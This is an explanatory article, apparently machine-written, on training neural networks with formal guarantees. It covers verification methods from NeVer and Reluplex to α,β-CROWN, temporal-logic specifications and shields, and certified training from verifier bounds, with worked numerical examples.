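# Training with formal guarantees: neural network verification, certified training, temporal-logic rewards and shields

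## What does it mean to train with a formal guarantee?

Training with formal guarantees is an area of machine learning that uses logic and automated proof to establish properties of a learned system, or to steer learning towards systems that have those properties. It applies formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits, to neural networks and to learned controllers for robots, vehicles and aircraft. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) traces both neural networks and formal verification to Alan Turing, who described trainable "unorganized machines" in 1948 and proved by hand in 1949 that a short program for factorials was correct.

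A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. Each of its layers multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the loss, a number that measures the error on a set of examples, is small. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour in advance, so developers usually judge a network by its performance on examples kept out of training.

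### A test score and a proof

A network that scores 99% on 10,000 test images got 100 of them wrong. We can reasonably expect a similar error rate on future images from the same source, but the test doesn't show whether the network will classify any particular new image correctly. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) points out that the space of inputs is effectively infinite, and that a network with good results on a large sample may still fail in new situations or on inputs chosen by an attacker. Testing every possible input is infeasible even for tiny images. Those in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible images.

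A proof covers a whole set of inputs at once. In the form Liu and colleagues use, it shows that the network's output lies in a set Y for every input in a set X, which may contain infinitely many points.

A factory robot might have a very small controller whose input is d, the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle on the right. The controller outputs a score for "right" and a score for "left", and the robot makes the move with the higher score. Albarghouthi gives the natural requirement that the output must never be "right" when there is an obstacle on the right. A specification, or property, is a precise version of that requirement, such as "for every d from 0 to 0.5, the score for 'right' is lower than the score for 'left'". The condition on the input is called the precondition, and the condition on the output is called the postcondition.

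Suppose training ends with the scores right = 1.5d and left = d + 0.2. An engineer tries d = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and "left" scores higher each time. But at d = 0.5, "right" scores 0.75 and "left" 0.7, so the robot turns towards the obstacle. This refutes the property, because 0.5 is a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but violates the postcondition. The three passed tests could not prove the property because they did not check any other distance.

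Now suppose the engineer retrains the controller and obtains right = d and left = d + 0.2. The property is true, because "left" is always 0.2 higher than "right". A fast way to look for a proof is to compute with ranges instead of single numbers. If d lies between 0 and 0.5, "right" lies between 0 and 0.5 and "left" between 0.2 and 0.7, so the difference, right minus left, lies between −0.7 and 0.3. That range includes positive numbers, so the proof fails.

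The range from −0.7 to 0.3 is an over-approximation, meaning a set that contains every value the system can take and possibly some it cannot. The true difference is always −0.2. The calculated range is wider because the calculation treats the two scores as independent, although both come from the same d. Albarghouthi gives a more extreme example, a network that adds an input to its own negative. Its output is always 0, but for inputs between 0 and 1 the same arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. If an over-approximation lies entirely inside the permitted region, so do the true values, but if part of it lies outside, the true values may or may not be permitted. More computation can sometimes settle the question, for example by splitting the range of d into slices. When d is between 0 and 0.1, "right" is at most 0.1 and "left" is at least 0.2, which is a proof for that slice, and five such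 slices cover the whole range.

A verifier is a program that looks for proofs or counterexamples of this sort. It typically returns one of three answers: the property holds, the property fails, or unknown. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always proves a true property or finds a counterexample to a false one. The range calculation over all of 0 to 0.5 is sound and incomplete. Definitions differ slightly on false alarms, where the verifier reports a violation that does not exist. Liu and colleagues count these as failures of completeness, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts them as failures of soundness. Both definitions require an answer of "proved" to be right, which is the important part for safety. All the methods that Liu and colleagues survey meet this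 requirement, and some give up completeness for speed.

None of this helps with choosing the property. Nobody can state mathematically what recognising a cat means, so neural network verification nearly always checks partial requirements. The most studied is robustness, which means that small changes to an input, such as making an image slightly brighter, don't change the classification. Writing requirements for a particular machine takes someone who knows the machine, and even an expert may miss cases. Albarghouthi is one of the verification researchers who think that specifying requirements is harder than verifying them.

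### Decisions over time

The property above concerns a single decision, but whether the robot collides with anything depends on a long series of decisions and on how the factory responds. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, usually models this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and in the systems discussed here it is often a neural network.

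The usual aim is a policy with the highest expected return. The return adds up future rewards and gives later ones less weight:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement learning* illustrates it with a penguin that earns 1 whenever it lands on a fish, and with γ = 0.9. At that value a reward on the eleventh step counts for about 35% of the same reward on the first.

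A policy with a high return can still be unsafe. Suppose the factory robot earns a reward of 10 for a delivery, with γ = 0.9 again. A long route takes 11 steps and is safe, for a return of about 3.5. A short route takes 6 steps but ends in a collision once in a hundred runs, with a penalty of 100. Even if every collision happens on the first step, where the penalty is not discounted, the short route's expected return is above 4.8, so the policy that sometimes collides has the higher return. A large enough penalty would reverse the order, but choosing it requires knowing the probability of a collision, which the designer often does not know.

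Logic can express the requirement directly. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs, including operating systems, which are meant to run indefinitely and so have no final answer to check. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which grew out of that proposal, starts from observations that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is at the charger". It combines them with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and adds operators for time.

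| Operator | Formula | Meaning for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Next (X) | X stopped | At the next step the robot is standing still. |
| Always (G) | G not collision | At no step, now or later, is there a collision. |
| Eventually (F) | F charger | Now or at some later step the robot is at the charger. |
| Until (U) | waiting U clear | The robot waits until the path is clear, and the path does become clear. |

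Operators can be nested. "G F charger" means that at every point another visit to the charger is still to come, so the visits never stop. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) describes an office robot whose formula requires it to visit two offices again and again, never enter the conference room while the room is in use, and reach the break room at least once. A related language, signal temporal logic (STL), handles measured quantities and time windows, such as "the speed stays below 2 for the next ten seconds". An STL formula also gives a number for how far a run satisfies or violates it. Researchers call this number robustness, but it is unrelated to the robustness of classifiers to altered inputs.

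"Never collide" is a safety property, and "eventually reach the charger" is a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines the distinction. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of behaviour, because the good event may yet occur. A log file can therefore prove that a robot has collided, but however long it is, it can't prove that the robot will never reach its charger. With a deadline, as in "reach the charger within 100 steps", the requirement becomes a safety property, because a robot that hasn't reached the charger by the hundredth step has permanently failed.

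Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the "until" formula in the table holds if the robot never stops waiting before the path is clear (safety) and the path eventually clears (liveness).

Safety and liveness properties require different proofs, and Pnueli describes both. To prove safety, one shows that a condition holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it. To prove liveness, one can assign each state a whole number and show that it falls at every step until the goal is reached. Since a whole number cannot fall below zero, the system must eventually reach the goal.

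### Where formal methods enter learning

The simplest approach is to verify the network after training. The developer freezes the weights and runs a verifier on them, as Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella did with their tool NeVer in 2010. The verifier doesn't change the network, so if it finds a counterexample, the developer retrains.

Researchers can also change the training loss. In the example above, the upper end of the range for right minus left was 0.3, and training can lower that bound along with the ordinary error until the quick calculation proves the property. Other methods add a penalty for violating a logical rule. In either case, training only makes the property more likely to hold or easier to prove, and the guarantee comes from a sound check on the final weights.

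In reinforcement learning, the specification can define the reward. Software typically turns an LTL formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress through the task, and rewards the agent when the automaton registers success. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish this kind of work, which encourages a policy to meet a specification, from verification, which aims to prove that it does.

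Another option is to learn a proof along with the controller. The proof is a second function, for example one that assigns a number to each state and satisfies conditions that together imply the robot can never cross from the safe states into the unsafe ones. A verifier then has to check those conditions, since a learned function may not meet them.

Finally, engineers can filter a policy's actions without changing the policy. A shield sits between the learner and its environment and blocks or replaces any action that could violate a safety specification.

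Falsification, a search for inputs or runs that break the specification, often appears alongside these methods. It is good at finding faults, but Manganaris and colleagues stress that a search that finds none does not guarantee that the system meets the specification.

### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

These methods differ so much that calling a controller "verified" conveys little by itself. It helps to ask what is guaranteed, about which object, from what moment, and under which assumptions.

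A formal guarantee covers only the property that was proved. Albarghouthi discusses a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017. The network scores possible manoeuvres, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. One of the properties requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 when an intruder is more than 55,947 feet away and moving slowly while the aircraft itself flies fast. This does not establish that doing nothing has the lowest score, so it does not guarantee that the aircraft holds its course. In an MDP, the guarantee may also be only a probability, such as a 99% chance that a run satisfies the formula.

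Formal guarantees can be about different objects. The aircraft property is about a network as a function from inputs to outputs. Other guarantees concern a program that contains a network, a policy acting in a model of its environment, or the running system with its sensors and motors. A guarantee about one of these does not automatically hold for another. The factory robot may satisfy "never right when d is at most 0.5" and still collide, if it turns right at d = 0.6 and a single step covers 0.7 metres. Catching that error requires analysing the controller and its surroundings together, which Liu and colleagues explicitly leave out of their survey.

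Formal guarantees differ in when they take effect and how long they last. A check after training doesn't protect people while a robot is still learning by trial and error on the factory floor. A guarantee attached to a reward usually concerns the best possible policy under that reward, which training may never reach. A shield can act from the first step if it is built before learning begins. A proof about a network covers particular weights, so it no longer applies if anyone trains the network further.

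A formal guarantee holds only under its assumptions. The robot's property assumes that d is the true distance, so the proof does not apply if the sensor is faulty. Verifiers may use exact real arithmetic, while the hardware rounds. Proofs about behaviour over time need a model of the environment, and Manganaris and colleagues find that richer specifications generally require stronger assumptions and more computation. In their comparison, the methods that support the most complex temporal formulas assume known dynamics in a discrete environment. Methods based on learned certificates scale better and can work from sampled transitions, but they cover only simpler requirements, such as staying inside a region or settling into a stable state.

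*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, describes a case that shows how much the model matters. A spacecraft with a robotic arm must grasp a piece of debris without colliding with it. The engineers formalised 20 requirements, verified the system statically and with monitors at run time, and experimented in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors caught faults the team had deliberately injected. The testbed also exposed gaps between requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation and what the hardware could do.

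## How were neural networks first verified, and how did verifiers grow?

### Checking an agent again after it learns

A proof about a system no longer applies once the system learns something new. Diana Gordon, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, worked on this problem a decade before NeVer. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) covers software agents that engineers verify before deployment and that keep learning afterwards. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human. That rule is too general to check, so Gordon worked with specific properties such as "never delete a user's file".

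These agents contain no neural networks. Each one follows a plan written as a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows, where each arrow is labeled with the actions that allow the move. In Gordon's example, a far rover collects samples, an intermediary rover carries them to a planetary lander, and the lander sends data to Earth. One safety property is that the intermediary never delivers while the lander is transmitting. One liveness property is that once the far rover has delivered, the lander eventually receives.

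A model checker, a program that searches every reachable state of a finite model, can determine whether both properties hold. The computation grows quickly with the number of agents, because the checker has to cover every combination of their states. Three agents with 45 states each have 91,125 combinations. An agent that has to respond quickly can't repeat the whole search after every learning step, so Gordon worked out which steps need no new check.

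Deleting an arrow or narrowing its condition preserves every property that held before, because the new plan allows only behaviour that the old plan allowed. Adding an arrow or widening a condition can allow new behaviour that breaks a property. Some learning steps move a condition from one arrow to another. If the move makes no new state or action reachable, it preserves every property of the form "never p", but it can still break a property of the form "after p, eventually q" by creating a loop. For example, a rover might now stay in a state it used to leave, which isn't forbidden but may prevent it from ever making its delivery.

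For widened conditions, Gordon wrote quick tests that check only the change. The test for "never p" checks whether the newly allowed actions include p, and it is both sound and complete. The test for "after p, eventually q" is sound but rejects some harmless changes. In experiments with three 45-state plans, a full recheck of such properties took about 2,870 seconds on average, while the quick test took about six millionths of a second. Half of the quick test's verdicts on these plans were false alarms. Gordon accepted this because an agent could try a long series of alternative learning steps in far less time than one full recheck.

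The results don't carry over to neural networks. A typical network has no finite list of states to search, and its inputs are continuous. A training step also tends to change many weights at once, so it is very different from deleting an arrow.

### How NeVer works

*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska, Pulina and Tacchella, 2018) dates the first attempts at rigorous verification of neural networks to the early 2000s, mostly for use in aircraft. The survey treats NeVer, which Pulina and Tacchella built, as the start of the line of work that uses automated reasoning.

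Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), consider a network with one hidden layer and a single numerical output. The property is that the output stays between two limits, l and h, for every input in a given box. The hidden units apply the logistic function, an S-shaped curve also known as the sigmoid:

σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʳ)

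No algorithm can decide every question about formulas that contain functions of this kind, so NeVer first replaces the curve with something simpler. The curve is steepest at r = 0, where its slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over any stretch of length p. NeVer cuts the horizontal axis into steps of length p and covers the curve on each step with a box of height p/4.

With p = 0.5, each box is 0.125 high. Between r = 0 and r = 0.5, the curve rises from 0.5 to about 0.622 and the box covers 0.5 to 0.625, so the fit is close. Between 1 and 1.5, the curve rises only from 0.731 to 0.818, while the box reaches 0.856. Smaller steps give tighter boxes. For any p, the network made of boxes produces a range that contains the real network's output, so it is an over-approximation.

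NeVer then writes the box network as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", and passes them to a solver called HySAT, which checks whether any input leads the box network outside the limits. If HySAT shows that none does, the real network is safe as well.

If HySAT finds a violation, it returns a small range for each input. NeVer takes the midpoint of each range and runs the real network on that point. If the output breaks the limits, the point is a true counterexample and NeVer reports that the network is unsafe. Otherwise, NeVer treats the counterexample as spurious, a product of the loose boxes, then divides p by a fixed number and repeats the procedure with finer steps. Testing one midpoint can't rule out a violation elsewhere in the returned ranges, so NeVer may carry on when a real counterexample lies close by. This can waste time, but it can't produce a false "safe" result,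 because NeVer reports "safe" only after a proof.

Pulina and Tacchella call this procedure counterexample-triggered abstraction refinement. NeVer tightens every box by the same factor, whereas in the better-known counterexample-guided version, the counterexample also determines which part of the abstraction to tighten.

### The robot arm

The main experiment concerns a PUMA 500, an industrial robot arm with six joints. The network takes the six joint angles and predicts the position of the arm's hand along one axis. It has three hidden units and 25 adjustable parameters. A simulator supplied 141 training examples, and in every one the hand was between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, the range Pulina and Tacchella regard as safe. They wanted to prove that the network never predicts a position outside this range.

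The network was accurate by ordinary standards, with a typical error of about 2.4 centimetres on examples left out of training. But NeVer found joint angles for which the network predicted a position outside the safe range, and even outside ±0.55 metres. The tightest range NeVer could prove was ±0.575 metres, about 64% wider than the safe range.

The table gives the verdicts and total times from the study, with and without the automatic repair described below.

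| Limits on the prediction | Original network | With automatic repair |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 m | Unsafe, 1.95 s | Unsafe, 9.50 s |
| ±0.400 m | not reported | Unsafe, 6.74 s |
| ±0.425 m | not reported | Unsafe, 24.93 s |
| ±0.450 m | Unsafe, 3.15 s | Safe, 3.11 s |
| ±0.550 m | Unsafe, 6.87 s | not reported |
| ±0.575 m | Safe, 6.16 s | not reported |
| ±0.600 m | Safe, 0.79 s | not reported |

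The hardest queries were those closest to the true limit of the network's output. The first, coarse set of boxes was enough at ±0.6 metres, but at ±0.575 NeVer went through its loop 11 times, and the steps shrank from 0.5 to about 0.19.

Starting with very fine steps would have been too slow. On an easy query (±0.65 metres) for a network with three hidden units, HySAT took 0.13 seconds with steps of 0.5, about 30 seconds with steps of 0.05, and about 27 hours with steps of 0.005.

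### Repair by retraining

Pulina and Tacchella also used the spurious counterexamples to improve the network. The real network behaves acceptably at these points but the looser box network doesn't, so they suspected that these points mark weak spots.

They first tested this with help from the simulator. At one spurious counterexample, the network predicted 0.484 metres, but the correct position was 0.17. They added this input to the training set with its correct answer and trained a new network, for which NeVer proved a range of ±0.4. A second round with another counterexample reduced the range to ±0.355, almost the target. For comparison, they also trained ten networks in each round with a randomly chosen extra example instead of the counterexample. The best of these reached ±0.47 in the first round and ±0.4 in the second.

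In practice there may be no simulator to supply correct answers, so the automatic version of the repair labels each spurious counterexample with the network's own output, retrains, and continues the loop with finer boxes. This plausibly helps because the network's output at that point is within the limits, and training on it should encourage the next network to stay within them there too. The result was weaker than with the simulator. NeVer could prove ±0.45 metres, which improves on ±0.575 but is still more than a quarter wider than the target.

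The comparison with random examples is good evidence that the counterexamples carry useful information, at least for this arm. But it covers only two rounds on one small problem, and Pulina and Tacchella had no theory to explain the effect. In some cases, adding one example left NeVer unable to prove limits it had proved before, so retraining offers nothing like Gordon's guarantee for deleted arrows.

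A blog post, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, raises three further objections. The repair loop repeatedly retrains the network, which is practical when training takes 0.64 seconds but not when it takes days. The hand's position can be calculated from the joint angles using geometry, so no network is needed. And if the output only has to stay within a range, a programmer can add a line of code that clips it.

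The last objection seems right for this property. Clipping the output would have guaranteed that it stayed within ±0.35 metres, although it would not have made the prediction of 0.484 correct. A verifier is more useful for properties that no such filter can enforce, for example that small changes to an input cause only small changes in the output. Pulina and Tacchella moved to a property of this type in 2011.

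### Splitting on ReLU units

Later verifiers mostly dealt with networks of ReLUs. The graph of a ReLU consists of two straight pieces, which makes exact reasoning possible, as a small example shows. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the network

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − w · ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with w = 1.

The property is that y is never below −0.5.

Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, repeats the range calculation from the factory robot example layer by layer. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. This gives a lower bound on y of 0 − 1 = −1, so the property remains unproved.

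That value can't occur. It would require x₁ + x₂ = 0, which forces both inputs to be 0, and also x₁ − x₂ = 1. As with the robot's two scores, the calculation doesn't account for both expressions depending on the same inputs.

Now split the problem according to the sign of x₁ − x₂.

- If x₁ is less than x₂, the second ReLU returns 0. Then y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU passes its input through unchanged. Then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is also at least 0.

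The property holds in both cases, so it holds everywhere, and the true minimum of y is 0. Splitting alone would not have been enough in the second case, because intervals would again subtract a number as large as 1 from a number as small as 0 and give a lower bound of −1. The proof works because the network is linear once the sign is fixed, and x₁ cancels out of the formula. For larger networks, linear programming replaces this algebra by finding the exact minimum of a linear formula under linear constraints.

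Training can also make the interval calculation succeed. The calculation's lower bound is −w, so reducing w to 0.5 during training would let plain intervals prove the property. Training on a verifier's bounds is based on this idea.

The number of cases makes splitting difficult. Each ReLU unit can be active, passing its input through, or inactive, returning zero, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Guy Katz and colleagues, who published the verifier Reluplex in 2017, proved that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof builds small networks that imitate the "and", "or" and "not" of logical formulas. A method that quickly verified every ReLU network could therefore also quickly solve a large family of logical puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method. This result concerns the worst case, so a particular network may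 still be easy to verify.

Reluplex avoids most of the splits by postponing them. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, and at first treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables. A search for a violation of the property above might begin with x₁ = x₂ = 0 and an output of 0.6 for the second ReLU, which gives y = −0.6. This satisfies all the linear constraints, but the ReLU of 0 is 0, not 0.6. Reluplex corrects one of the two variables and then repairs any linear constraint that the correction broke. It splits on the sign of a ReLU's input only if that ReLU repeatedly needs correction.

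Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. Leofante and colleagues explain that one part of such a solver picks truth values for statements such as "this unit is active", and another part checks whether the corresponding inequalities can all hold together. If they can't, the solver records the reason and never tries that combination again. Other researchers used mixed-integer programming solvers for the same task, with a variable for each unit that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't.

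Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, the experimental aircraft system whose 1,500-point property appeared in the previous section. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five possible manoeuvres. Each has 300 ReLU units in six layers, a hundred times the number of hidden units in the robot-arm network. Reluplex proved some properties and found counterexamples to others, but many queries took hours and some timed out. Reluplex also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so its proofs were open to the numerical errors that affect verifiers in general.

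### Faster bounds

Timon Gehr and colleagues gave up completeness for speed in AI2, published in 2018. It applies abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s for analysing programs. The analysis runs a program on simplified descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. NeVer had used the same theory earlier, with intervals as the descriptions.

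AI2 mainly describes possible values with zonotopes, shapes that preserve some of the connections between variables. In the example, we write x₁ as 0.5 + 0.5a and x₂ as 0.5 + 0.5b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. Then x₁ + x₂ becomes 1 + 0.5a + 0.5b, and x₁ − x₂ becomes 0.5a − 0.5b. If a later layer subtracts the difference from the sum, the terms with a cancel and leave 1 + b, which gives the exact range of 0 to 2. Interval arithmetic would give a wider range, from −1 to 3.

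AI2 loses this precision at a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative. It cuts the shape where the sign changes, applies the right rule to each part, and covers both results with one new shape. The new shape usually contains some values that the network can't produce, but using a single shape keeps the number of shapes from doubling at every unit. Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on 20 networks, including convolutional image networks, which the exact methods of the time could not handle.

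Linear bound propagation is a related technique. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries the resulting formulas back to the inputs. In the example, the first ReLU causes no difficulty because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. The second has an input z between −1 and 1. The line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) lies on or above the ReLU over that whole range, so

ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5(z + 1).

With this line in place of the second ReLU, we get

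y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂ + 1) = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, where it equals −0.5. Linear bounds are therefore just tight enough to prove this property without splitting, whereas interval bounds were not. The stricter property that y never falls below −0.1 is also true, but the verifier would have to split to prove it.

### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers for ReLU networks use branch and bound, which combines splitting with bounds that take little compute. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, describe it as a search through a tree whose root is the original query, with no decision made about any ReLU.

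At each point in the tree, the verifier computes bounds. If they rule out a violation, it closes that branch. If it finds an input that violates the property, the search ends. Otherwise it picks a ReLU unit whose sign is still undetermined and branches on whether the unit is active or inactive. Closing every branch proves the property. The method is complete if it uses exact linear programming at the ends of the branches, because a network has finitely many units to split.

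The running time depends heavily on how early the branches close. In our example, the linear bounds prove "never below −0.5" without splitting, but proving "never below −0.1" takes one split. In a network with thousands of units, a good choice of which unit to split next can save a great deal of work, and researchers are still improving the rules for choosing it.

The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN. It calculates linear bounds mainly by multiplying matrices, which graphics processors do quickly, and it can work on many branches at once. The α stands for adjustable slopes. When a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, many lines can serve as its lower bound, and the verifier searches for the slopes that give the tightest final bound. The β stands for extra parameters that incorporate the splits already made into the bound.

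Elsaleh and colleagues sped up repeated queries in Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Finding out how far an image can change before a network's answer changes, for example, typically takes several runs with larger or smaller input regions, and verifiers normally start each run from scratch. The new method records every combination of active and inactive units that the verifier has found impossible. If a later query covers a smaller input region of the same network, the verifier can skip those combinations because they are still impossible. The largest speedup was a factor of 1.9.

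The reasoning resembles Gordon's, since in both cases the earlier result still applies to a smaller set of possibilities. But Gordon's problem had a fixed question and a changing agent, while the proof from Elsaleh and colleagues requires the network to stay the same as the question changes. Further training makes the recorded combinations unsafe to reuse.

### What became of NeVer

NeVer2, the successor to NeVer, also combines learning and verification in one tool. It uses the software library *pyNeVer*, by Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella. The first version of NeVer2 relied on outside verifiers such as Marabou. *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks* (Demarchi and Guidotti, 2022) describes a later version with its own verification algorithms.

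NeVer2 represents sets of values as star sets, each defined by a centre, a list of directions, and linear constraints on how far one may move in those directions. In complete mode, it splits the set in two at every ReLU whose input can have either sign. The result is exact, but the number of sets can double at each such ReLU. In approximate mode, NeVer2 keeps a single set and encloses each such ReLU in a triangle, whose upper side is the line used in the linear bound above. Each triangle adds a variable, so the linear programs grow. A mixed mode treats some units exactly and the rest approximately.

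Demarchi and Guidotti tried to use counterexamples to choose those units. Their procedure first runs the approximate analysis. If the result overlaps with the forbidden outputs, the procedure picks a point in the overlap and searches for an input that produces it. If it finds such an input in the permitted region, the network is unsafe. Otherwise, the procedure ranks the units by the area of their triangles and by their influence on the network's output at the nearest input it found, then repeats the analysis with the highest-ranked units treated exactly.

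This is the targeted refinement that the original NeVer lacked, but in tests on the ACAS Xu networks it performed no better than NeVer2's existing algorithm. Demarchi and Guidotti still thought the approach could be improved. One possible weakness is the search for an input, which samples points around the best one so far and may stop far from the target output.

### Speed and size in competition

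Since 2020, developers have compared their tools at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) summarise two recent editions. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the seventh for July 2026 in Lisbon.

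At VNN-COMP, every tool gets the same networks and properties, with a time limit for each query. A tool scores by proving a property or finding a counterexample, and a wrong answer loses many more points than a right one gains. The score therefore depends on how many queries a tool settles in time, and a tool with a high total may not be able to handle the largest network. α,β-CROWN had the highest score at VNN-COMP (2021) and came first again in each of the next three years.

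The ACAS Xu networks are still among the competition's benchmarks and show roughly how much faster verifiers have become. The competition has allowed 116 seconds for each of these queries, and the strongest tools settle all or nearly all of them. Reluplex needed hours for some of the same queries in 2017. Part of the speedup comes from faster hardware rather than better algorithms. The technique has also reached commercial engineering software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run the verifier on these networks from MATLAB, starting with the R2026a release.

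The size of network that verifiers can handle is harder to summarise, because the difficulty of a query also depends on the property. In 2022 the benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Some of its properties let only one pixel change, while others let all of them change. When only one pixel can change, the inputs to most ReLU units probably keep the same sign, so the verifier has few units to split into cases. A much smaller network can be harder to verify if its inputs may vary widely and many units can be either active or inactive.

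## How does a verifier's bound become a training loss?

A verifier can fail to prove a property that a network has, as interval propagation did in the earlier example with two ReLUs. One remedy is to use a stronger verifier. Another is certified training, which computes the loss from a weak verifier's bounds and changes the weights until that verifier succeeds. Most research on certified training concerns the robustness of image classifiers to changes of up to ε in every pixel value.

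### Two approximations of the worst case

Ordinary training lowers L(f(x), y), where x is an image, y is its correct class, f(x) is the network's list of class scores and L is the loss. For robustness, the quantity to lower is the worst loss in the box of allowed changes:

L*(x, y) = max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ that differ from x by at most ε in every pixel value.

Finding this maximum exactly is as hard as verifying the network, and training would require finding it many times for every image. Researchers therefore approximate it.

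Adversarial training approximates the maximum from below. It searches the box for an image with high loss, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves back into the box whenever a step leaves it. The loss at the point it finds can't exceed the maximum, but a better search might find a point with a higher loss.

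A verifier approximates the maximum from above. Define the margin for a wrong class as the score of the correct class minus the score of that wrong class. The classifier is right when every margin is positive. For each wrong class, the verifier computes a number that the margin never falls below anywhere in the box. The standard classification loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the margins and rises when any of them falls:

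L = log(1 + Σ e^(−margin)), summed over the wrong classes.

Inserting the verifier's lower bounds in place of the margins therefore gives a loss at least as high as L*.

Suppose there are two classes and the smallest margin in the box is 0.5. PGD finds a point with a margin of 0.8, and interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1. The adversarial loss is then 0.37, the true worst-case loss is 0.47, and the interval loss is 1.31. The classifier is robust on this image because the smallest margin is positive, but the interval bound is too loose to prove it.

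Minimising the adversarial loss alone rarely produces a network that a verifier can certify on many inputs. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 72.41% of the test images correctly under attacks that changed pixels by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, but their verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten. Ten images is a small sample, but De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, found a similar result on 500 images, of which the verifier certified 1.2%. One of his adversarially trained networks did better on another dataset, TinyImageNet, reaching 17.4% for changes of up to 1/255.

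### One training step

The earlier example was y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − w · ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1 and the property that y is never below −0.5. The interval lower bound is −w. A loss that measures how far this bound falls short of the property is

max(0, w − 0.5).

At w = 1 the loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1, because a small increase in w raises the loss by the same amount. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the step size, so one step of size 0.6 gives w = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The interval bound is now −0.4, which is enough to prove the property using intervals alone.

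Adversarial training would have left w at 1, because the true minimum of y was already 0 and no attack could have found a violation. The training step made a true property easier to prove, but it also raised the output for the input (1, 0) from 0 to 0.6. If 0 was the right answer, the network is now less accurate.

Linear bounds would have avoided this problem. They give a lower bound of −0.5w, or −0.5 at w = 1, so a loss computed from them is already zero and the weight doesn't change. Experiments have mostly found that training works better with looser bounds, although this example suggests using the tightest bounds that are computationally feasible.

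### From linear programs to intervals

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published one of the first practical methods in 2018. They enclosed each ReLU whose sign was undetermined in a triangle, which turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program. Solving one for every image at every training step would be far too slow, so they used its dual, a second program whose solutions each give a valid bound on the first. They found a good dual solution with one backward pass through the network. The resulting bound is differentiable, so ordinary training software can optimize it. On MNIST, they trained a classifier with a provable error below 5.8% when each pixel could change by up to a tenth of the brightness range.

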